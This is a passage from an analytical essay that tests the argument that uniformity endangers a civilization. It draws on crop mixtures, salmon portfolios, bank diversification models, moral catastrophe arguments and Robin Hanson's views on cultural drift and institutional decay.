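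The trial also compared mixtures with the more susceptible glutinous rice grown alone, which is an easy standard to beat. Planting only the hybrid would have avoided much of the blast too, at least until a strain evolved that could attack it. But farmers wanted glutinous rice, and mixing let them grow it with little disease. The trial is strong evidence that resistant plants can protect susceptible ones, but weaker evidence that a field is safer with two varieties than with the better one alone.

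### Evidence from other crops and from animals

*Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?* (Gibson and Nguyen, 2020) combined 102 studies covering 81 pairs of host and parasite. In 55 studies of crops, mixtures had about half as much disease as single varieties. In experiments on other hosts, many of them on social insects and water fleas, greater genetic diversity reduced parasitism by about 20%. But 22 studies of natural populations showed no consistent relationship between diversity and parasitism. The average correlation was −0.03, and individual studies found strong correlations in both directions.

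Gibson and Nguyen had expected crops to benefit most. Crop varieties contain little genetic variation, and breeders often rely on single genes with large effects for resistance. Researchers also know how resistant each variety is before they plant it, so they can choose mixtures that are likely to work. The 50% reduction is therefore an estimate for mixtures that people chose with a known disease in mind. Differences between societies mostly arose for other reasons, and nobody has tested them against the dangers a civilization might face.

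Even selected mixtures sometimes fail to reduce disease. Gibson and Nguyen cite an earlier analysis of 11 studies of stem rust in wheat, in which mixing varieties reduced the disease by 28% on average, but some mixtures had more rust than single varieties. Mixing also raises yields less than it reduces disease. Across many crops, mixtures yield about 2 to 4% more than single varieties, and the advantage is larger where parasites are common.

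Diversity may still protect natural populations despite the weak result, because parasites can also create diversity. If a parasite mostly attacks the most common lineage, rare lineages gain an advantage and the population becomes more varied. A survey might then find many parasites in a diverse population, even if the diversity was limiting their numbers. Among threatened species, more diverse populations did tend to have fewer parasites (a correlation of −0.54), but Gibson and Nguyen added this comparison after planning their study, so it needs a separate test.

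These averages reveal little about the risk of losing everything, which is the main subject of the monoculture argument. Paplauskas therefore also examined how much outcomes varied in *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model* (2026), which re-analyzed 211 comparisons from 48 studies of animals and bacteria. More diverse hosts had fewer or less successful parasites on average, but diversity had no detectable overall effect on how much parasite success varied relative to its average.

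Paplauskas argues that the effect of host diversity on how much outcomes vary should depend on how diverse the parasites are. With a single strain, a uniform population is either mostly susceptible or mostly resistant, so some populations escape and others do very badly. Mixing the hosts should make outcomes more alike. With many strains, at least one can usually infect a uniform population, so uniform populations are more consistently at risk. Mixing the hosts should then make outcomes better on average but less predictable.

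The data gave this idea some support, but only for parasites that infect a single host species. Host diversity tended to lower variability when those parasites were uniform and to raise it when they were diverse. Neither effect was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was. Nearly all the studies of uniform parasites were done in laboratories and most studies of diverse parasites in the field, so the setting might explain the difference instead.

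The reduction in average parasite success was statistically significant only for single-host parasites. A parasite that can live on several species is probably less sensitive to small genetic differences within one of them. Variety gives little protection against a threat that affects every member in the same way.

### Forests with one main species

Some natural forests persist even though they look like monocultures. Ecologists have traditionally called a stand monodominant when at least 60% of its canopy trees belong to one species, according to *Rarity of monodominance in hyperdiverse Amazonian forests*. Such stands occur in every tropical region, including the Amazon, where a hectare of ordinary forest may contain more than 250 tree species.

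In the Congo basin, the dominant tree is often *Gilbertiodendron dewevrei*, a long-lived legume with large seeds, deep roots and a high tolerance for shade. *The spatial propagation and increasing dominance of Gilbertiodendron dewevrei* examines its spread through the east of the basin. *First evidence of a monodominant (Englerodendron, Amherstieae, Detarioideae, Leguminosae) tropical moist forest* describes 21.73-million-year-old fossils from an Ethiopian forest that was also dominated by one kind of tree.

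These forests are a good reason to doubt that uniformity always leads to collapse, but they are much less uniform than a banana plantation. Up to 40% of the canopy can belong to other species. The dominant trees grow from seed, so they are not clones like Cavendish bananas, and over many generations natural selection can favor those that resist local diseases. The evidence is also skewed, because ecologists can study only the stands that survived.

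The comparison suggests that the danger of uniformity depends on whether the members of a group are alike in the respect that a threat exploits. Uniformity in one respect is not very informative by itself, because a forest can have one main species and many genotypes, just as a country can have one official religion and many ways of earning a living.

### The mathematics of averaging

Investors have a formula for how much protection they can get from averaging. Suppose someone divides money equally among *n* holdings. The return on each varies from year to year with a standard deviation of σ, which is a measure of its usual distance from the average. Every pair of holdings has a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if their returns are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The variance of the whole portfolio, meaning the square of its standard deviation, is then

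σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ].

This follows from the general portfolio equation, which *Performance of salmon fishery portfolios across western North America* (Griffiths, Schindler and colleagues, 2014) applies to fish. The equation adds up the variance of each holding and the covariance, or shared movement, of each pair. Each holding makes up 1/n of the portfolio, so its variance contributes σ²/n², and all *n* together contribute σ²/n. There are n(n − 1) pairs, counting each in both directions, and each contributes ρσ²/n², for a total of (1 − 1/n)ρσ².

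The table shows the portfolio's standard deviation when each holding has a standard deviation of 20%.

| Number of holdings | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 14.8% | 17.3% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 6.6% | 14.2% |
| No limit | 0% | 6.3% | 14.1% |

Adding unrelated holdings always makes a portfolio steadier, and enough of them can make it as steady as the investor likes. If the holdings have a correlation of 0.5, ten of them reduce the spread from 20% to 14.8%, and no number can reduce it below 14.1%, the level that two unrelated holdings reach. In general, holdings with a correlation of ρ can never reduce the spread more than 1/ρ unrelated ones would, so even a correlation of 0.1 limits the benefit to that of ten unrelated holdings.

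The number of countries or cultures in the world is a poor guide to how well they protect each other, because protection also depends on how closely their fortunes are correlated. Two hundred governments whose fortunes had a correlation of 0.5 would provide slightly less protection than two whose fortunes were uncorrelated.

As with the five regions in the opening section, diversification leaves the average for any one period unchanged, but steadier returns help someone who reinvests them. An investor who gains 50% in one year and loses 50% in the next has an average return of zero, but has $75 left from every $100. The investor would still have $100 after splitting the money equally, at the start of each year, between two such holdings that always moved in opposite directions.

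### Salmon in Alaska and the Snake River

Bristol Bay in Alaska has one of the most valuable salmon fisheries in the United States. Several hundred populations of sockeye salmon breed in the rivers and lakes that drain into it, and each fish returns to its birthplace to spawn. Scientific American's *Taking Stock in Diversity* describes how much these populations differ. Males that breed in deep lakes grow large humps to attract females, while those in shallow streams have slim bodies, because a hump sticking out of the water would attract bears. Some fish spend one year in fresh water before going to sea and others spend two, so they are not all at the same stage of life when a bad year comes.

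In a 2010 paper in *Nature*, the ecologist Daniel Schindler and colleagues used five decades of records from the bay to estimate that annual returns varied 2.2 times less than they would with a single population. Without this diversity, poor returns would close the fishery every two or three years, rather than about once in 25 years. The single-population figures are calculated, because nobody can observe the bay with only one population.

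A fairly small increase in spread can make extreme years much more common. On a bell curve, multiplying the spread by 2.2 would make a once-in-25-years low happen about once in five years. The estimated increase in frequency for the fishery is larger, probably because salmon runs do not follow a bell curve.

The several hundred salmon populations of Bristol Bay make the total vary 2.2 times less than a single population would. By the portfolio formula, about five unrelated populations of equal size would achieve the same reduction, and several hundred would achieve a reduction of more than ten times. The comparison is rough because the real populations differ in size, but it suggests that their good and bad years often coincide. They still differ enough to make fishery closures about a tenth as frequent as they would be with a single population.

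Salmon in the Snake River, which runs through Idaho and neighboring states, show how this protection can decline. Moore, McClure and colleagues (2010) found in *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon* that more than 90% of the river's Chinook populations had become more synchronized over 40 years. The Bristol Bay sockeye showed no such general change. In a simulation, this synchronization lowered the Snake River salmon's total productivity relative to its variance and reduced the benefit of having many populations.

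Hatcheries and large dams became more common on the Snake River over the same period. They may have made the salmon and their habitats more alike, but Moore and colleagues could not separate their effect from other changes. The comparison with Bristol Bay also involves a different species in a different climate. Griffiths and colleagues found a similar pattern across more places. Chinook runs in Alaska were about 2.5 times as reliable as those in the contiguous United States, and salmon generally did worse where people had altered the rivers more.

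Griffiths and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in each group of salmon came from populations rising and falling together. It was 87% for Snake River Chinook and 45% for Bristol Bay sockeye. A river system can therefore lose much of its protection without losing any populations, if they start to rise and fall together. The same is true of investments. In the table above, ten holdings have a spread of 8.7% at a correlation of 0.1 and 14.8% at 0.5.

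This is a problem for anyone who tries to keep a civilization diverse by counting its parts. Societies could keep their own flags, languages and governments while relying more and more on the same fuel, crops or economic theory. They would seem as diverse as before, but their worst years would be more likely to coincide.

### Why more variety cannot remove every risk

Systematic risk is the part of the formula that does not shrink as *n* grows. For salmon, one source is a large change in ocean climate. *Using market models to evaluate returns versus risk in ecological portfolios* treats ocean climate as the "market" for 21 threatened populations of Pacific salmon and measures how strongly each responds to it. Two populations from different rivers may add little protection if they respond to the ocean in the same way.

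Whether a risk is systematic also depends on what else the owner holds. A drought is a systematic risk for a farmer with ten cornfields in one valley, but it threatens only part of the portfolio of an investor who owns corn and oil. An owner can therefore protect against a systematic risk by adding something that the risk doesn't affect.

Spreading risk beyond a portfolio gets harder as the portfolio grows. A fishing company that expects a decade of poor catches can invest in forestry, but a civilization that includes every human society has no other society to invest in. It can still prepare for a shared danger by keeping reserves of food or knowledge, or by strengthening every part of itself.

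### The insurance hypothesis

An investor who keeps fixed shares in every holding gets steadier returns without a higher average, but the mix of species in an ecosystem can change with conditions. In 1999, the ecologists Shigeo Yachi and Michel Loreau modeled the effects of such changes mathematically to study the insurance hypothesis, the idea that an ecosystem with many species keeps functioning because some do well when others fail. In the model, extra species made productivity steadier over time and could also raise its average.

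Growing two grasses in a meadow can raise its average yield. Suppose one grass produces 10 tons in a wet year and 2 in a dry year, the other does the reverse, and wet and dry years are equally common. Either grass alone would average 6 tons a year. If each always covered half the meadow, the total would be 6 tons every year, which is steadier but no higher on average. If the better-suited grass could take over the meadow each year, the total would be 10 tons every year. Real grasses do not spread that fast, so the actual gain would be smaller.

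Both benefits depend on species responding differently to the same conditions. Two grasses that both need rain provide no insurance against drought. Once a meadow has a productive grass for every kind of weather, another species adds little.

The higher average also depends on connectedness, as Bostrom's correctives do, because the successful grass has to be able to spread. But if it drives out the other grass completely, the meadow has nothing to fall back on when the weather changes. Schindler made a similar point about salmon to Scientific American, saying that populations that are weak now can easily become the strong ones later. A manager who protected only the most productive runs would improve the catch for a while but give up the insurance that the weaker runs provide.

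Past success can mislead here, as it did with the uniform crops. During a long run of wet years, removing the dry-weather grass raises the yield each year until a drought comes.

### Banks that diversify in the same way

Diversification can make each member of a group safer while making it more likely that they all fail together. *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (Haldane and May, 2011) illustrates this with a simple model. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and Robert May, a zoologist at Oxford, wanted to know what banking could learn from the study of ecosystems and epidemics.

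The model has N banks and N kinds of asset whose values vary independently. A bank that holds only one kind has a small probability, ε, of failing because that asset loses too much value. If every bank holds a different asset, the probability that all of them fail is ε^N. If every bank holds an equal share of every asset, the banks are identical, so either all of them fail or none does. Haldane and May give the probability that all of them fail in this case as N^N ε^N/N!, where N! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N.

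The table applies their formulas to five banks with an ε of 10%, the same numbers used for the five regions in the opening section.

| | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that all five fail | Average number of failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each bank holds a different asset | 10% | 0.001% | 0.5 |
| Every bank holds a fifth of each asset | 0.026% | 0.026% | 0.0013 |

Diversification makes each bank almost 400 times safer, so any sensible banker would choose it, but it also makes it 26 times as likely that all the banks fail together. Banks that each hold a different asset all fail only if every asset does very badly, whereas banks that hold the same mix all fail if the assets do very badly on average, which can happen even when one or two of them hold up.

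The five regions in the opening section had the same average number of failures whether or not they shared a weakness. Here, making the banks identical reduces the average from one bank failure every two periods to about one every 770. If individual failures were the only harm, identical banks would be far better. Separate banks would be preferable only if a total collapse were more than about 2,000 times as bad as the failure of one bank.

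By this reckoning, most industries should accept the small risk of failing together. The case for keeping the parts different is much stronger when a total failure would be permanent, so the monoculture argument applies more strongly to a civilization than to a group of banks that a government can rescue. The case also depends on why the parts are alike. Banks in this model become alike by sharing their risks, which makes each of them much safer, whereas farmers who all plant the same clone get no protection from doing so.

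Haldane and May view identical banks less favorably than this arithmetic would suggest, and they report that more realistic models consistently lead to the same unhappy conclusion. The simple model leaves out what happens once banks are in trouble. A bank that needs cash may have to sell assets quickly, which lowers their price. Other banks that hold the same assets then lose money and may have to sell too. The shock grows as more banks fail, so assets that looked unrelated in ordinary years can lose value together in a crisis.

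Haldane and May write that, before the financial crisis that began in 2007, banks became increasingly alike as they tried to diversify. They relied on the same kind of short-term borrowing from financial markets, bought similar packages of loans, and used the same sort of model to estimate how much they could lose. *A simulation of the insurance industry* investigates a related problem by modeling insurers that use the same risk models. An error in a shared model can affect every firm that uses it, even if their customers have nothing in common.

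*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* examines the resulting conflict of interest. Each bank wants the mix of assets that is safest for itself, while a regulator who particularly wants to avoid several failures at once would prefer the banks to hold different mixes. Ordinary rules do not resolve this. If a regulator requires every bank to hold enough capital to keep its own risk of failure at 0.1%, for example, the banks could still all fail on the same day.

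Haldane and May suggest that regulators should pay more attention to diversity across the whole system, and require larger safety reserves from the banks whose failure would do the most harm. Applying such rules requires an authority that oversees the whole system. This complicates the case against central control, because that authority may be able to preserve differences between banks that competition would remove. But it could also impose the same mistaken rule on all of them.

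### Connections between different parts

Variety does not guarantee stability when the parts depend heavily on one another. In the 1960s, many ecologists believed that an ecosystem with more links between its species would be more stable. May tested this in 1972 with models of many species that affected each other at random. Each species would have been stable alone, but the whole system became unstable when mα² was greater than 1, where *m* is the average number of links per species and α is their average strength.

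With 10 links per species, for example, the average strength has to stay below about 0.32, and with 40 links, below about 0.16. Even if the species in such a model are all different, adding more of them does not prevent the collapse if the links are too many or too strong. Real ecosystems are not random, and ecologists have since looked for structures that let complicated ones last.

Loans between banks can make the financial system more stable or less stable. If a failing bank owes equal amounts to ten others, each bears only a tenth of the loss, and they may all survive a loss that would have ruined a single lender. More connections therefore make a chain of failures less likely to start, but if the losses are large enough to bring down the lenders too, the chain involves more banks. Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2017) found in *Pathways towards instability in financial networks*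 that as banks become more integrated and diversified, their links can form loops that amplify financial trouble, even though people generally expect both trends to make the system more stable.

Engineers and foresters often deal with this by dividing a system into compartments with few links between them. Haldane and May recommend considering the same approach for banks, by splitting up the largest or separating risky trading from ordinary lending. A compartment can contain a failure even when everything inside it is alike, just as a firebreak can protect the pines on one side from a fire on the other. But separation also keeps out help, so a bank that cannot borrow from the others may fail during a bad week it could otherwise have survived. And when a failed bank has fewer lenders, each of them loses more.

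## What kind of failure could strike a whole civilization's values and institutions?

Mixtures, portfolios and compartments each protect against a specific threat, such as a fungus, a poor year at sea or a fall in asset prices. Whether they could also protect a civilization depends on what could go wrong with all of its values or institutions at once. The four main possibilities are that everyone shares a moral error, that a culture drifts into values that undermine it, that institutions decay with age, and that an adversary learns the weakness of the one system in use.

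The table matches each candidate with the parts of a crop epidemic.

| | Host | Disease | Resistance | Reserve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared moral error | Everyone who holds the belief | The belief, and the practices that depend on it | Free inquiry, and a hearing for the people harmed | Societies or minorities that never accepted it |
| Cultural drift | A culture | Changes that leave it less able to sustain itself | Caution about change, and some way to test it | Cultures that did not change in the same way |
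| Institutional decay | Laws, agencies and governments | Growing rigidity | Simple, separable parts that people can replace | Rival institutions |
| Adversary | Everyone who relies on one system | An attack designed for that system | Quick detection and repair | Systems of another kind |

Only the adversary closely resembles a blight. The other three failures start within the civilization, as if the corn of 1970 had failed because of its inherited trait alone, with no fungus to exploit it.

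### A moral error that everyone shares

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, gives two arguments that present-day society is probably committing serious, large-scale wrongs without knowing it. The inductive argument is that most other societies, past and present, have done so, and this one is unlikely to be the exception. A passage reproduced in *quotes moral uncertainty* gives the example of the Romans, who made real progress by abolishing human sacrifice and thought themselves civilized for it. They still crucified people and kept slaves, and could not see how much more progress remained.

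The other argument is that a society can go wrong in so many ways that it would be surprising if it had avoided them all. Linch (2019), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe (Summary)*, lists several. People may be mistaken about who matters morally (animals, for instance), about what harms them, about which problems are most urgent, or about whose job it is to solve them. If a society has a 95% chance of being right on each of 15 major issues, its chance of being right on all of them is only

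0.95¹⁵ = 46%.

As Linch notes, this assumes that the issues are independent. If the society were always right or wrong on all 15 together, the chance of getting them all right would be 95%. If it were never wrong on more than one, the chance would be 25%. But Linch also thinks that 95% confidence on each issue is far too high and that 15 issues are too few, and correcting either would lower the estimate.

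Both arguments assume that moral beliefs can be mistaken in roughly the way factual beliefs can. The failure they describe is also odd because it need not cause any visible breakdown. A society that keeps slaves can go on getting richer, whereas a potato field with blight turns black within days.

The English slave trader John Newton was deeply religious and had no moral scruples about his work, according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*. He came to regard it with horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously. The people chained in the ships already knew that something was wrong. An error that seems to go unnoticed may therefore be one that only its victims notice, because nobody with power listens to them. Errors about animals or future generations could be even harder to correct, because these victims cannot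 argue their case.

Britain did correct this error, and unexpectedly fast. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how pamphlets, petitions and a boycott of slave-grown sugar spread across the country within a few years. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution held the movement back for a time, but activists in Britain persisted, enslaved people across the Atlantic resisted, and Britain abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown gives the circumstances of the American Revolution and its aftermath much of the credit for the campaign beginning in the late 1780s and not earlier. If he is right, the moral case was not enough by itself, and a society without such a shock might have waited much longer.

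Separate societies give a moral error more chances to be noticed. If one society has a 10% chance of recognizing a particular wrong in a given century, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent societies will. But Williams's inductive argument is a reason to doubt that societies recognize wrongs independently, since so many of them made serious moral mistakes. A society that recognizes the wrong must also persuade the others.

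Williams's own remedies do not rely on having many societies. As Linch outlines them, they include more research into moral philosophy and the facts it depends on, such as animal consciousness. Societies should also save resources to make amends with, and keep their laws and customs easy to change. Playing it safe would not work, because some of the possible errors lie in opposite directions. Abortion might be a grave wrong, for example, but so might preventing it. Linch later worried that a society flexible enough to adopt better values quickly, as Williams recommends, could also quickly adopt horrifying ones and then be unable to get rid of them.

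### Hanson's account of cultural drift

Hanson believes that something has already gone wrong with the way cultures change. *My Culture Posts* lists dozens of his posts on the subject and an April 2024 essay, "Beware Cultural Drift". He was still developing the argument in October 2026.

He begins with cultural evolution, in which people copy behavior from one another and useful habits spread. He considers it the main reason humans have done so much better than other animals. Cultural evolution doesn't require anyone to understand why a custom works, because communities with helpful customs grow while those with ruinous ones shrink or disappear.

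In Ivan's interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson distinguishes behavior that individuals can vary from norms that a whole group enforces. An employee can't ignore a company's rules about documents just to see whether that works better. If the rules are bad, competition with other companies has to correct them. He argues that competition between cultures has to weed out bad norms about marriage, government or morality in the same way.

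He thinks this competition between groups matters more than improvement within them. He says that more of today's species come from fragmented habitats such as coral reefs and rivers, and that industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few large ones. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he adds that industries improve mainly because good companies replace bad ones. Managers can make a fortune by repairing a company's culture, and they can fire almost anyone, but they usually fail to repair it.

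Four conditions determine whether competition can keep cultures on course, and Hanson believes all four have become worse since 1700.

| | Around 1700 | Today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of cultures | Hundreds of thousands of peasant communities | One or two hundred national cultures, with largely one elite culture above them |
| Selection between cultures | Strong, through famine, disease and war | Weak, and mostly through differences in birth rates |
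| Time for the world economy to double | About 1,000 years | Less than 20 years |
| Attitude to cultural change | People tried to keep their customs | Activists and youth movements seek change |

States caused the first large loss of variety. In the late nineteenth century, France forced its peasant communities to adopt a common language, common measures and a single market, and nation-builders did much the same elsewhere. In the twentieth century, ambitious people around the world learned to fit into the same international organizations and came to resemble each other. Hanson accepts that food, clothing and holidays still differ from place to place, but he worries about deeper matters, such as how people marry and how many children they have.

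Selection weakened because people became richer, healthier and more peaceful. A village that took up a harmful custom in 1700 might not have survived the next famine, but a rich country can keep one for generations. Meanwhile, economic growth has shortened the time cultures have to adapt by a factor of about 50.

Hanson dates the change in attitudes to around 1900, when modernist artists and thinkers began looking for ways to remake culture. High schools also brought teenagers together, and youth movements became a major source of new values. These movements choose their causes for many reasons, but rarely because a change would help their society last. Hanson calls a change "drift" if neither selection nor an older, well-tested response to circumstances guides it.

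He sees falling fertility as the main symptom. He blames it on several shared norms, such as having children later and giving each child a lot of attention. He expects the population to fall, then the economy to shrink, and then innovation to slow. Societies would also become less liberal, because liberal habits would no longer bring the innovations that once made those habits worth copying. Eventually, groups with many children would take over, as he says the Christians did in Rome by doubling every 20 years for three centuries.

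The Amish, who number about 400,000, have doubled about every 20 years for more than a century. At that rate, they would need a little over 14 more doublings, or almost 290 years, to reach eight billion. Hanson sees them and the Haredim, who are strictly Orthodox Jews, as a reserve population, so he doesn't expect humanity to die out. But humanity could survive without democracy, gender equality or open inquiry, just as the banana trade survived without Gros Michel.

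Ivan suggested that small communities could preserve the best of the old civilization, as monasteries preserved ancient books. Hanson replied that this would save only some of it. Much industrial knowledge survives only while people practice it, often on a scale that a small community could not support. New rulers might also hunt down and destroy whatever offended them.

### Is there a monoculture, and is low fertility a symptom?

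Survey evidence counts against the idea that the world's values are still converging. Hanson's April 2024 post *World Value Drift* discusses a study of 40 World Values Survey questions, covering more than 400,000 respondents in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Overall, national values moved apart. Variation between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on the importance of obedience in children. Rich Western countries became more individualist, while Asia and Africa hardly changed.

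Hanson calls this mildly good news but thinks there is still far too little variety. He argues that the new differences have little to do with fertility, that elites outside the West are probably closer to Western values than their compatriots are, and that other people tend to follow elites eventually. He may be right, but the post gives no measurements of elite opinion. The survey began long after the peasant cultures were destroyed, so it is better evidence about the recent trend than about the overall loss of variety.

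Ivan pointed out that religious and conservative families tend to have more children, so some variety remains even in matters that affect survival. Hanson answered that even ten kinds of culture would be very few compared with hundreds of thousands. But ten could still provide most of the protection. If each had a 60% chance of ruining itself over some long period, the chance that at least one of ten independent cultures survived would be 99.4%, compared with 40% for a single culture. Having hundreds of thousands would help mainly if almost every culture went wrong, or if useful new customs were so rare that only a very wide search would find them.

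*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* raises a different problem, which is whose standards to judge drift by. If the Amish replace liberal societies by having more children, cultural evolution seems to be working as usual. The losses Hanson fears are losses by the standards of the culture that would disappear. Hanson replied under the post that people who value their culture have a reason to protect it, and that looking at it from outside lets them see the threat. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the argument more modest, since low fertility may show that a culture won't last, without showing that its values are mistaken.

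The link between low fertility and drift is uncertain too. Contraception, city life and long education reached many societies at about the same time, and could have lowered birth rates even in cultures that had little else in common. In that case, more variety would help only if some cultures responded differently to these changes, as the Amish and the Haredim do.

The forecast of decline also depends on the claim that a smaller population will innovate less. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, which Ivan wrote after the interview, calls this the weakest part of the argument. The UN projects that the world's population will peak around 2080, but the economist Charles Jones, whose growth model Hanson cites, wrote that his results "are not a forecast". Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two leading scholars of cultural evolution, think that formal education and scientific institutions have made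 innovation depend less on the number of people. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics.

Hanson accepted that human-level AI could replace the missing people if it became cheap enough in time, but he doubted that this would happen in the next 50 to 100 years. His doubt looks weak now that AI systems are making major discoveries in mathematics. But AI might not fix the underlying problem, because an economy run by machines could keep growing while its culture kept changing unchecked. Ivan ultimately accepts that the world has a badly adapted monoculture, but not that it will collapse in the next century.

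### Why world government might rot

Hanson also worries that institutions can rot, gradually losing the ability to change, which is a different problem from a drifting culture that changes too freely. His Overcoming Bias post on world government compares systems that keep growing and improving with systems that decay.

Biospheres and industries with many diverse firms accumulate innovations over time, whereas individual organisms age and die, older firms grow more slowly than young ones, and empires rise and fall. Industries also innovate much less when a few firms dominate them or when regulators around the world impose the same intrusive rules, which Hanson thinks happened to nuclear power.

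Software is his clearest example of how decay works. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, usually haphazardly, once-separate parts come to depend on one another. A program with 10 parts has 45 pairs that might interfere with each other, and one with 100 parts has 4,950. Changes become increasingly expensive, so the owners make fewer of them. Programmers can restore some flexibility by reorganizing the code, but owners eventually replace nearly every large program. Legal systems seem to become tangled in a similar way. The Roman emperor Justinian had his empire's laws restructured and simplified, much as programmers reorganize old code.

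Hanson leaves open whether a world government would renew itself or decay. In his examples, the systems that renew themselves are mostly populations, while those that decay are mostly individual members. Life on Earth keeps adapting partly because organisms die and others take their place, and an industry improves partly because customers abandon failing firms. A world government would have no rival to replace it, which makes it more like an aging firm than an industry. But it could replace its own parts, for example through elections or by letting provinces try different policies and copying the successful ones. Hanson asks whether keeping global institutions simple and modular, with few dependencies between them, would be enough to prevent decay.

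His evidence is uneven. The research he cites found that a firm's chance of dying does not depend on its age, but if firms rotted, we would expect that chance to rise as they aged. A later addition to the post mentions a 2023 study in which ancient states became more vulnerable as they aged. Biospheres are a poor example because scientists know of only one, and nobody would be here to study it if it had failed.

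Institutions do not have to be alike to face this danger. If two hundred states decay but were founded at different times, some are still young when others fail, and their people can learn from each other or move. Under a single government, every region would decay at the same time.

### An adversary who learns the system

The best counterpart to a pathogen is a person, organization or machine that studies a system to exploit it. Computer security specialists made this comparison about Windows in 2003, but the reasoning also applies to constitutions, voting procedures and payment systems. An attacker could exploit AI models that share a flaw in the same way.

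Uniformity makes an attack more profitable because the attacker has to find the weakness only once. Suppose an attack costs $1 million to develop and earns $10 from each victim. Against a million people who use the same system, it would earn $10 million. If the same people were split equally among 20 different systems, an attack on any one of them would earn $500,000 and lose money overall. The attacker might not bother, so variety can reduce the number of attacks as well as the damage from each.

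If a president discovers a way around the limits on the office, imitators can use it only in countries whose constitutions have the same gap. If every country had copied the same constitution, they could use it everywhere. Shared beliefs can also be exploited. If everyone defers to the same religious or scientific authority, someone who gains control of it, or convincingly fakes its approval, can mislead them all at once.

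Variety helps less against an adversary who does not need to make a profit. A government or a fanatical movement might pay for 20 separate attacks.

### Where values differ from crops

In a field planted with a single crop variety, any strain of fungus that can infect that variety can spread through the whole field, so evolution favors that strain. Moral errors need not work this way. A mistaken belief about animals, for example, does not mutate into a more convincing form each time someone refutes it. Uniformity therefore gives no particular reason to expect more moral errors, but it makes an error more widespread and removes the contrast with other societies that might expose it.

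People who benefit from an error can adapt their arguments for it, though. Sugar was the most profitable plantation commodity, according to HistPhil, so planters had strong reason to find new defenses of slavery when the old ones failed. Values and institutions can also drift or decay without an opponent, while an intelligent adversary can adapt much faster than a fungus.

The best reply to the fear of a shared moral error is that a society, unlike a planted crop, can respond during a crisis. British abolition is good evidence of this. The campaign took about 20 years to end the slave trade and more than 45 to end slavery, which was far too slow for the people enslaved in the meantime, but the failure was not permanent.

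The same reply is much weaker against the other dangers. Drift happens because people change their values so readily, and they might easily make another harmful change while trying to correct the last one. Institutional decay is the loss of the ability to respond. A response to an adversary may come too late, since an attack on a computer network can be over before anyone agrees on what is happening.

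Crops and values also differ in how people measure success. An Irish farmer in 1846 could see that the harvest had failed. Values have no such measure, so Hanson looks instead at whether a culture lasts. In *Moral Compromise*, he compares a culture to a sports team that keeps losing. The team may care about things other than winning, but if it never adapts, it will eventually disband. Survival is a reasonable minimum, since a culture that disappears can no longer pursue anything it values. But it is a poor test of whether the values are good, because slave-owning societies lasted for centuries.

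Without an agreed measure of whether a civilization's values have failed, the danger is harder to assess and to avoid. Critics can fairly ask how anyone would recognize such a failure. People inside that civilization would have the same difficulty, and might not realize for centuries that anything was wrong.

Finally, some uniformity is good. Farmers have no moral objection to planting a second variety of potato, but almost everyone would object to letting some societies practice slavery. When Hanson spoke about drift to 75 teenagers, many were horrified by the idea of encouraging variety on slavery, war or democracy. He answered that a culture is more likely to save its most precious norms if it will compromise on many others, including by letting subgroups depart from those others to see what works.

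His examples show how much harm such experiments could do. He told Ivan that for-profit orphanages would raise many more children if they could sell them at 18, and that the ban on slavery prevents this. It was one item on a list of possible solutions, and not the one he prefers. But the experiment would harm children who had not agreed to it.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson offers a better standard for deciding which experiments to allow. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), she argues that people can improve their moral principles by trying new ways of living, and that they are more likely to correct systematic biases when everyone affected can take part. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with systems of free labor after abolition, and freed people helped shape the results by contesting the terms. By this standard, a society can encourage experiments with schools, work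 or local government while forbidding slavery everywhere. Enslaved people could not take part as equals, so even a trial that succeeded in Hanson's sense would provide little evidence about whether slavery was right.

### What would make an error permanent

How long an error lasts depends on how likely each generation is to correct it. With a 10% chance, the error lasts ten generations on average, and with a 1% chance, it lasts a hundred. Lock-in reduces the chance to practically zero, which makes an ordinary mistake permanent.

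A hostile takeover is the kind of failure that requires the fewest assumptions. The attacker has to find a shared weakness, reach everyone who has it before anyone can repair the system, and leave no working alternative. Even then, damage to a payment system or a power grid would be temporary if survivors could rebuild, so a takeover would be permanent only if the attacker also gained enough control to stop them.

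Decay might not be permanent, because a world government that became too rigid to solve new problems might also become too weak to suppress rebels. Its collapse, however bloody, would allow new institutions to form. To last forever, a decayed government would have to keep controlling people well after it had become bad at everything else. The surveillance that Bostrom described could make this possible if it required little human cooperation.

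Hanson also describes drift as temporary, because other cultures eventually replace the one that fails. Values would be lost permanently only if nobody revived them, or if the failing culture eliminated or absorbed every group that could replace it. Eliminating or absorbing all those groups would take far more coordination than an elite monoculture has today.

A shared moral error depends most heavily on lock-in to persist. While people are free to object and have enough power to be heard, they may correct it, as British abolitionists did. Without that freedom and the outside correctives Bostrom described, the error could last indefinitely, because a wrong that doesn't harm those in charge gives them no practical reason to stop.

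Locking in good values would carry the same risk. If the Romans had made their morality permanent after abolishing human sacrifice, they would have preserved that improvement, but also slavery and crucifixion.

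## Does rule by one controller make a civilization uniform?

To lock in one set of values, a ruler would have to make everyone adopt them. But a ruler could also lock in only his own power and let people live as they liked. A civilization under that kind of ruler would not be uniform, so the monoculture argument's third premise is not true of every civilization with a single controller.

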